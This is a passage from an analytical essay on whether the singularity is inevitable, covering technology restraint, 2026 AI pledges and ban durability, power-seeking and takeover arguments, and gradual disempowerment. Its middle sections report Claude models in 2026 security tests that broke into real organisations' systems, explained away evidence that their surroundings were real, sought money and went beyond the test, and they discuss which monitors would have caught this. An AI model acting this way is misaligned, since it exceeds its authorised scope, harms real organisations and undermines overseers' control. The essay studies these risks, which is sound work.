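However, the people who could have pursued these technologies may not have stood to gain their full value. Pfizer could not have earned much more by selling its covid vaccine a month earlier, and a country that cooled the planet would share the benefits with everyone else. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, since the potential gain to any one of them may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies can charge for what they make, so they have more to lose by holding back.

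Maas's examples include weapons, which are more obviously tempting to build. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust", even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. The United States also gave up nuclear-powered cruise missiles, partly because of the risks. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. These states were in an arms race, so even rivals don't build every weapon they can think of. But a bomb that could destroy a continent would have added little to an arsenal that could already destroy all of the continent's large cities.

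Mirror bacteria are a notable recent case. They would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror cells, argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create such bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would not be dangerous. The scientists thought that the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away, so they were not giving up a product that could be sold in the meantime. They did not object to mirror-image molecules for use as drugs, so they could keep much of the nearer benefit.

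### Could any case refute the claim?

None of these technologies clearly meets the condition that Barnett and his co-founders set, so the founders may be right. But Drago's complaint that nothing could refute their claim has some merit, because people usually learn that a technology gives an overwhelming advantage only when somebody uses it. Maas warns that people tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and that many decisions not to build something left no public record. If so, nearly all the technologies we remember as overwhelming will be ones that people developed.

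It would be fairer to judge a technology by what people expected of it at the time. By that standard, guns in Tokugawa Japan look like a counterexample, because Japan's rulers had seen guns help decide battles and still suppressed them. Defenders of the claim could reply that the Tokugawa had already defeated their rivals at home and the sea protected them from everyone else. That is a good reply, but it adds the condition that some rival must be free to adopt the technology. An enforceable worldwide ban on superintelligence would be an attempt to ensure that no rival is free to adopt it.

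It is also disputed whether superintelligence meets the original condition. Grace argues that if an AI would probably destroy the people who made it, it is worthless to them, and they have no deep economic incentive to build it. They might still build it by mistake, or because they would enjoy the benefits before they suffered the harm. Restraint therefore depends on what the builders believe about the danger. There is much less doubt that the systems that come before superintelligence meet the condition, since each improvement brings in money. In this respect AI is the opposite of the projects that, according to Maas, states found easier to abandon, which had a long and uncertain path ahead and no profitable uses along the way.

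### Delay and refusal

A forecaster who said in 1975 that a strep A vaccine was inevitable by 1995 would have been wrong, because regulators had the power to prevent it and did. The forecast would still be wrong if a vaccine arrived in 2050. A claim that a technology is inevitable by a certain date is false if people delay the technology past that date. If the claim has no date, only permanent refusal could make it false. Nobody can observe permanent refusal, because even after a thousand years without human clones, someone could still make one later.

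Barnett and his co-founders rule out permanent refusal but not delay, so they can be right even if every forecast of superintelligence by 2040 is wrong. Grace thinks people who worry about AI often overlook this difference and treat a temporary delay as no better than none. She calls this "a bad mental habit" and suggests that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

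Delaying a technology can make it easier to delay further. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a roughly constant fraction, as builders learned from experience. Then regulation and protest reduced the number of plants, so builders learned less and costs stayed high. Suppose each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. A plant then costs 80% of the original price after one doubling and 33% after five. If the industry stops at one doubling, its plants are about 2.4 times as expensive as they would have been after five, which makes them easier to refuse.

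AI would probably be different. A ban on the largest models would remove some experience building them, but manufacturers would keep improving chips for other customers, and researchers could still find better methods using small models. Dangerous systems may also need very little deployment, because a company can train and use them in its own laboratory. Each year of delay would therefore make the ban harder to enforce. The delay might still be useful if people used it to develop better enforcement or to learn whether they needed the ban.

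### What makes AI easier or harder to restrain

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote that the lessons of nuclear power would apply better to AI if powerful AI turned out to require large facilities and easily tracked equipment. The most advanced AI does require both. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images. Few companies can afford to fill one with chips, so the number of parties that must agree is small by the standards of arms control.

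AI Impacts notes that anyone who starts building a nuclear power plant in the United States is soon noticed, whereas a data centre that is training an AI may look just like one that is updating a search engine. Satellites can count data centres, but inspectors would need access to a company's records and staff, or to monitoring equipment in the chips, to find out what the chips are doing.

Falling costs are a more serious problem in the long run. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a model that cost $10 billion today would cost about $41 million in five years, which many organisations could pay. Methods also spread, because researchers publish them and move between companies. A finished model is a file, so if somebody steals or releases it, restricting it becomes about as hard as restricting encryption software was.

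Controls on chips have better prospects than Britain's ban on exporting machines, because nobody could rebuild ASML's supply chain from memory, whereas Slater could carry the design of a spinning machine in his head. But like the British ban, chip controls aim to keep a lead over a rival, and the country that imposes them goes on developing the technology. The controls would restrain AI in general only if the leading country also restrained itself.

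Spending on AI has also grown. AI Impacts put annual funding for AI at about $100 billion in 2023. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that by September 2026 technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, and that this investment was lifting the economy and the stock market. A government that stopped AI would now have to answer to shareholders and pension savers as well as to the companies.

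### How long a ban might last

Suppose several actors could build superintelligence but have all agreed not to, and each has a 1% chance per year of breaking the agreement. With two actors, the agreement has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of lasting ten years. With twenty, the chance is 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). If cheaper training let in new actors, so that the number started at two and doubled every two years, the chance would be 29%.

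Better enforcement makes a ban much more likely to last. If inspections and penalties reduced each actor's chance of breaking the ban to 0.1% a year, twenty actors would be about as likely to keep it for ten years as two actors are at 1%.

These calculations treat the actors' decisions as independent, which they probably are not. A war or a cheap new training method might tempt everyone to break the ban in the same year. If each actor's yearly chance of breaking it stays at 1%, this makes the ban more likely to last, because the breaches are concentrated in fewer years. In the extreme case, where all twenty actors would break the ban in the same years, its chance of lasting a decade is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Uncertainty about the 1% figure has a similar effect. If the true figure is equally likely to be 0% for everyone or 2% for everyone, the average is still 1%, but the chance that all twenty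 keep the ban for ten years rises from 13% to 51%.

Suspicion makes the ban less likely to last. In the game from the last section, a state that expects its rival to build does better to build too, and a larger group gives each member more rivals to worry about. If being in a group of twenty raised each actor's yearly chance of breaking the ban from 1% to 3%, the ban would have only a 0.2% chance of lasting ten years. This kind of dependence seems the most realistic of the three, since states watch one another closely and tend to fear the worst. People can reduce it by giving every member a reliable way to check on the others.

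A member that broke the ban would still have to build a superintelligence. Training a frontier model takes months and a very large data center, so the other members would have some time to notice and cut off the supply of chips. They would have less time as costs fell.

### Restraint at the end of 2026

The most far-reaching public proposal is still the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement is a petition, and no government has made it law.

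AI companies took up the idea of slowing down in the second half of 2026. In August OpenAI said it would slow the development of its new model Astra because of concerns about cybersecurity. After a short delay, it had released the model as GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the July incident at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

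His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

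Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators help outsiders see what a data centre is doing, though they don't slow progress by themselves. The second step would limit the pace of progress. Amodei wrote that this does not mean halting training, and that he had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on making AI safer could greatly reduce the risk.

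The response was quick. Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed the industry needs to "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access, while Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). This suggests that competition does not prevent rivals from discussing restraint. But an endorsement requires almost nothing of a company, and each of them could go on building while it waited for the others.

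Some critics suspected Amodei's motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the plan would concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse and writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader does have more to gain than its rivals from a rule that freezes everyone's position. This gives the companies behind a reason to resist the rule and is an argument for having governments write it, though it doesn't show that the rule would fail.

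On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers advanced AI in general, since the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, though it allows that laws might follow.

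The companies set dates for this on 3 December. By the end of the month, each is to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The companies made a softer promise about the board committees, which they "will aim" to convene by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor might find a fault that delays a model while the company corrects it, but a company that passed every audit could still make its models as intelligent as it liked, at any speed.

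In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If such limits worked, they would act directly on the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. Yet in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Only the first bears on whether a pause is possible; the others are reasons not to want one. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so he evidently thinks his own company has the choice.

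He also thinks competition can make companies more careful as well as faster. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. This could work for practices that cost little compared with the value of a good engineer, but a company seems less likely to give up its lead to attract recruits.

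Outside the United States, governments have mostly called for testing and talks. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States and China did not sign. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks. Before their December summit, all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed a non-binding framework that favours light regulation. This suggests that countries can agree about AI despite political divides, though so far they have agreed most easily on measures that require little of them.

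| Proposal or pledge | Main demand | Would it limit capability? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No superintelligence without scientific agreement and public support | Yes | Petition |
| Amodei's first step | Evaluators inside companies | No, but it would help to enforce limits | Anthropic has begun |
| Amodei's later steps and speed limits | Agreed or legal limits on the pace of progress | Yes, by slowing it | Proposal |
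| White House Accord | Controls, audits and oversight by the board | No | Voluntary, with dates |
| Paris Call | Outside tests and shared alerts | No | Voluntary, without dates |
| UN appeal | A global framework within a year | Depends on what countries agree | Appeal |

The two demands for real limits on capability are the ones that nobody has yet adopted. A campaign called Team Human is trying to change that. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow down AI. It has a large potential audience. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly.

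AI Impacts found that public opposition did much to restrain nuclear power, and that opponents cited accidents such as Fukushima for years afterwards. Opponents of AI may come to cite the incident at Hugging Face in the same way, although it hurt nobody. But 23 years passed between the cancellation at Bodega Bay and the Italian referendum, and another 24 before Germany decided to close its reactors. Opponents of AI will have to move much faster if superintelligence is only a few years away.

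## AI coercion: whether AI systems would force the outcome

If people don't stop building stronger AI in time, an AI might stop them from ever doing so. The argument that AI systems would force the singularity on people has five premises:

1. Somebody will build an AI capable enough to overpower or outmanoeuvre people.
2. A wide range of goals would give such an AI reason to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it.
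3. The AI will have goals like these and pursue them at people's expense.
4. It will succeed.
5. It will then go on increasing machine intelligence until there is superintelligence.

The premises up to the AI's success come from writers who ask whether AI will take over the world. Bostrom made the case in *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a version in numbered premises in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defended the bleakest version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It hardly matters to their arguments whether AI keeps improving after a takeover, which would be a catastrophe either way. But anyone who argues that AI coercion makes the singularity inevitable needs both the premise about continued growth and the premise about building, which depends on human choice.

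### Whether most goals call for power

Bostrom expects an AI to seek resources because of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that survival, resources, better technology and greater intelligence are useful for so many purposes that an intelligent agent will probably pursue them, whatever it ultimately wants. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares AI systems to drivers, nearly all of whom have to stop for fuel wherever they are going. An AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi could use more computers, and people might switch it off or want the computers back. It would be dangerous even if it were only indifferent to people and did not hate them.

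The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the thesis with decision theory. He imagined a superintelligence called Sia whose desires nobody has designed, so that they amount to a random draw from all possible desires. Each way the world could turn out, W, has a value D(W) for her. These values are independent of one another and have the same average. If P_A(W) is the probability of W when Sia chooses the act A, then A is worth

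Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

and she chooses the act that is worth most. Gallow proved that for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. If her only options were to seize a power station or leave it alone, the chance that she would seize it is 50%.

With three or more options, Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. If the values follow a bell curve, the spread of what an act might be worth is proportional to √Σ P_A(W)², which is 1 for an act with a certain result and 0.5 for an act that could equally well lead to any of four results. Acts with a wider spread are more often the worst option but also more often the best, so Sia chooses them more often. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, her chances of choosing the three available acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

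Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she can choose between two outcomes if she keeps them, but gets a fixed third outcome if she changes them. If all three values come from the same distribution, one of the first two outcomes is the best two-thirds of the time. For a similar reason, she tends to prefer acts that leave her more choices later. If she can take a prize today or wait and choose one of nine others, today's prize is the best only 10% of the time, so she waits the other 90% of the time.

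Gallow shows that this is not a desire to survive, using a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Roulette leads to more choices, so random desires often favour it. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. The bias against leaving things to chance may count against self-improvement, since Sia cannot know what she would choose once she was more intelligent.

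Gallow's results are a good argument against the view that intelligence by itself leads to a desire for power. They are less informative about the systems that companies actually build, because companies don't pick goals at random. They train AI to finish the long tasks customers want done, and for many of these it helps to have money and computers and to stay switched on. But much depends on the task. In one of Gallow's examples, an AI that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

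### How much power an AI would want

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. The second, which is stronger, is that they will pursue power. The third and strongest, which he calls catastrophic goal pursuit, is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeed. He illustrates the distinction with money, which most people would find useful and many work for, though few rob banks to get it. The argument for a takeover needs the third claim, because an AI that wants power may also want other things that hold it back.

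Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define an agent's power in a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from there on, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Suppose the agent can move to any of n states and must then stay there, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Its power is then the average of the largest of n such numbers, which is n/(n + 1). With nine states, its power is 0.9. An agent that has been switched off stays off, so n is 1 and its power is 0.5.

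Turner and colleagues proved that actions that keep more options open tend to be best for "most" reward functions, where "most" refers to the different ways of assigning the same rewards to states. For example, an agent that values being switched off at 3 and two other outcomes at 2 and 1 prefers to be switched off. But these values can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways, and being switched off is best in only two of them.

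Thorstad objects that such counting is little evidence of what a real agent would do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers on paper doesn't show that he might easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him more dangerous either, even though far more of the shuffled preferences would then favour a crime.

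He also proposes a thought experiment called Dreamland. Engineers replace the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the outside world, so the theorem implies that most agents would go there. Either that is right and AI is easy to make safe, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case counting options is a poor guide to its behaviour.

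Thorstad's objections refute the claim that mathematics alone can show that AI will seek power over people. Turner and colleagues offered their claim about gaining resources at others' expense as a conjecture and did not prove it. But the comparison with the old lady assumes that training shapes an AI's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's, which people who fear a takeover deny.

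### Whether training would give AI such goals

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, and cannot choose what goals the systems end up with. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplies energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. An AI could similarly learn to pursue something that only correlated with high scores during training. Researchers have seen this on a small scale. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when it was put in places with plenty of keys.

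People may also give an AI the wrong goal. In an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone on Earth tumours to test more drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old language model, whether it would do this. It answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that systems trained on nearly everything people write will not misunderstand instructions so crudely. He accepts that they will be misaligned to some degree, but an AI that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned too. A takeover requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to another goal that disempowerment doesn't deter it.

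The usual reply is that an AI can know what people want without wanting it too. In its September assessment of its models' intrusions during security tests, Anthropic (2026) reports that its model Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical. What a model says in an interview is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when a goal is at stake. But price-fixing is far less serious than disempowering humanity, so Thorstad can still say that nobody has seen misalignment on the scale that a takeover requires.

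If researchers found a reliable method of aligning AI, so that it accepted people's decisions about its use and development, the premise about goals would fail. For that to happen, everyone able to build such a system would have to use the method, or the aligned systems would have to contain the others. But successful alignment would also make people more likely to choose the singularity, because fear of losing control is one of the main reasons they give for slowing down. Amodei already cites the prospect of building AI safely as a reason not to stop.

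### The break-ins of 2026

By 2026 researchers had real incidents to study as well as thought experiments. Anthropic examined four in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error let the models reach the real internet. One model searched for money to pay for something it needed to get to its target. That looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, since nobody had asked the model to acquire money.

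Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless. The models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and kept trying to finish the task even when this could do harm. But all of them stuck to the exercise they were given, and some tried to stop. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions or work with other AI systems, and no goal beyond the task. In Thorstad's terms, the incidents support the claim that AI systems will pursue means such as money, but not the claim that they will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

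The model in the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, kept saying it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely took these statements at face value, but by September it thought it had been wrong to make strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own words. When its researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So it would respect a limit it could not explain away. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

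Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 after deliberately turning on its internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

These incidents show that an AI can work alone for many hours and get into the systems of real companies, which most people could not do. But they do not show that it could keep what it had taken while people tried to get it back, let alone defeat a government.

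Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed. It also acknowledges that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

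Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing. If the review is right, people are safe from a takeover for now mainly because nobody has built an AI that could carry one out. That protection will weaken as models improve, regardless of the models' goals.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. Cotra also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training to work on safety after the incidents. So far, bad behaviour by AI has made its builders more cautious rather than coercing them.

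### Whether an AI would win

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. An AI with such an advantage could ignore threats, and people could no longer correct their mistakes. Whether a single AI could gain one depends heavily on the pace of progress. An AI six months ahead of its nearest rival would be only about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubled every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubled every month.

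Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that any AI will get so far ahead of people. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise them. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people can limit the power of AI systems with audits, monitoring and narrow permissions. They expect that AI systems will have to be shown to work on minor tasks before anyone trusts them with major ones, so a system that took its instructions disastrously literally would fail early. They also predict that AI will do little better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

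The break-ins partly support their point about permissions. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the testers had cut the models off from the internet as intended. But the incidents also count against the idea that AI gets access to important systems only after it has earned trust, because these models got access through somebody's mistake. AI companies also give new models large amounts of the companies' own research to do, so a dangerous model might have great responsibilities inside the company before it had any elsewhere. The slow spread of AI through factories and offices would offer little protection against that.

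Other people hope that AI systems will keep one another in check, as rival states sometimes do. An AI that tried to seize power would have to defeat other AI systems as well as people. This could work if progress is slow enough for several systems to stay similarly capable, but they may all fail in the same way if companies train them by similar methods. Anthropic tested whether AI monitors would have noticed its incidents. Monitors that check a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the same behaviour.

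A balance of power among AI systems would also not necessarily slow the growth of intelligence. Each system might be at risk of being overtaken by another, which would give it a reason to improve itself as fast as possible. People could lose control of this growth, and it could lead to superintelligence, even if rivalry prevented any one AI from taking over. This is a serious weakness in relying on rival systems to prevent the singularity.

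### Whether the winner would go on

Chalmers suggested that the first superhuman AI could make the singularity inevitable if it wanted more intelligent successors. This is plausible if that AI has no equal, since nobody else could then stop it. But Chalmers also allowed that people or their successors might decide that a singularity would be bad and block the research, so he left open whether the first such AI would want one.

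Bostrom gave a reason to think an AI would force the outcome. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* quotes his view that an AI would place a very high value on becoming more intelligent if its goals were fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence, with a decisive strategic advantage. But he presented this as a special case. Once an AI had that advantage, it would have no rivals to outpace, so further intelligence might be worth less to it. It could still want more intelligence to solve hard scientific problems or to guard against a human revolt, and an AI with an endless goal, such as calculating pi, might always want more.

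An AI that wanted a more intelligent successor would face the same problem people face now, how to make something more intelligent than oneself that shares one's goals. The desire to keep one's goals is on Bostrom's list of convergent means, and Gallow's analysis supports it more than anything else on the list. An AI that could not solve the alignment problem would therefore have good reason not to build a successor, and to stop people from building one. If it trusted copies of itself to share its goals, it might make more of them or run them on faster computers instead. Such an AI would do the job of Goertzel's AI Nanny, even though people had not built it for that purpose. An AI takeover could therefore either stop the growth of machine intelligence or force it to continue.

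An AI takeover could force the singularity only if the AI that took over was not yet superintelligent. If only a superintelligence could overpower humanity, people would already have built one before the takeover. Similarly, if an AI gained its decisive lead through an intelligence explosion, the takeover could not have started that explosion. The AI would have to be strong enough to defeat people, perhaps because they had come to depend on it, and still aim to become much more intelligent or to create something that is. Such an AI may well be possible, but this is a much narrower category than AIs that take over.

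### Multiplying the premises

If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. Being 95% sure of the conclusion would require being about 99% sure of every premise, including the claims about the goals of an AI that nobody has built yet.

Carlsmith did this calculation for his own argument, which concludes that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It has six premises, which Thorstad restates, and the 2021 report gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

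| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI that pursues goals | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity is fully disempowered | 40% |
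| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Either figure is high enough to justify a great deal of effort to reduce the risk, but far too low to make the outcome inevitable. An argument for the singularity would also have to multiply that figure by the chance that the AI then goes on to bring it about.

Yudkowsky distrusts calculations of this kind. He uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for breaking an event into many steps and giving each a moderate probability, which produces a small total. People often forget that later steps become more likely if the early ones happen, and they overlook other ways the event could come about. For instance, companies will build many powerful systems, and only one of them has to take over. Suppose there are ten, and each has an 80% chance of having dangerous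 goals and an 80% chance of succeeding, all independent. At least one of the ten will then almost certainly do both. The total rises from 33% to about 51%, because the remaining three premises still have to be true and more attempts don't help with those. For example, if the first AI to win blocks all further growth, the other nine never get a chance to continue it.

The probability that somebody will build such an AI is not fixed, because people can still decide not to. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. But the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, and they campaign for an international ban.

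## Gradual integration: growing reliance on AI in the economy and the state

People could also lose the power to stop AI without any AI taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen through many small decisions that each make sense. It argues that companies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people, and that AI could remove this need. The argument doesn't assume that AI systems seek power or that AI improves in sudden jumps.

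### Why institutions need people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or shop elsewhere, but they also do so without trying. Companies pay workers, who spend their wages, so companies make what people want to buy. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives it a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think we tend to overlook this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

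If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Employers have reason to switch to AI because they can copy a system that does a job well, and they pay no payroll taxes or pensions for it. Expectations can also speed up the change. If students avoid a profession because they expect AI to take it over, employers soon can't find enough skilled people and have to use AI.

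Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a government funded by taxes on AI companies might become like a state funded by oil. Such states need little tax from their citizens, who tend to have less say in government. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders or side with protesters, but automated forces might not. AI could also draft laws so complicated that people would need an AI to understand them.

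The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas that ruined the people who held them have tended to die out with those people. But if AI systems write and recommend most of what people read, and answer most of their questions, a harmful idea could spread even if it ruined everyone who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in early 2023. Journalists wrote about Sydney, their articles became training data, and other companies' models could then imitate the personality after a few lines of prompting.

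If the government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them. Companies could also use their profits to influence the government, as tobacco companies did for decades. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit calls relying on one institution to correct another a shell game. People who hear about the economic problem say that the state will solve it, and people who hear about the state say that culture or democracy will. Each answer is reasonable, but it relies on another institution that is also coming to need people less.

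The argument depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. If one essential task in ten still needs people, they can still bargain because the economy depends on them. But rising wages would not show that people are safe. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages grow while AI takes over the early tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones.

### A tax office that cannot go back

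Suppose a national tax office has 10,000 inspectors and buys an AI to draft their letters. The AI then starts choosing which returns to audit, because it finds more fraud than the inspectors do. Each year 8% of the inspectors retire or resign. The office sees no need to replace them and closes its training school. Taxpayers use AI to prepare longer returns, and parliament passes more complicated tax laws because the AI can handle them. None of these decisions is foolish, and the office collects more tax each year at a lower cost.

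After one year, the office could go back by hiring 800 people. After ten years it has only about 4,300 inspectors, and if the new returns take a person twice as long, it would need 20,000. If it reopened the school and trained 1,000 inspectors a year, their number would level off at 12,500, because 8% of the staff still leave every year. No minister ever had to decide whether the country should depend on AI to collect its taxes. The government could still go back by simplifying the tax laws or building more schools, but this would now mean reforming the whole tax system.

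Historians of technology call this lock-in. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that it often depends less on which technology is better than on sunk costs, routines and accidents. One of his examples is the width of railway tracks. The United States had more than twenty widths before the Civil War helped to make one standard. The example also shows that people sometimes replace an expensive system after building it.

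The tax office could have kept the ability to return to manual processing by having inspectors handle a tenth of the returns themselves. But this would have cost money every year and looked wasteful as long as nothing went wrong.

### Altman's gentle version

Altman finds the same gradualness reassuring. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". He observes that people soon go from being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will get rich so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before. He hopes the jobs of the distant future will look as fake to us as many of today's jobs would to a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago. He also thinks people have a lasting advantage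 over AI, because people care about other people and not much about machines.

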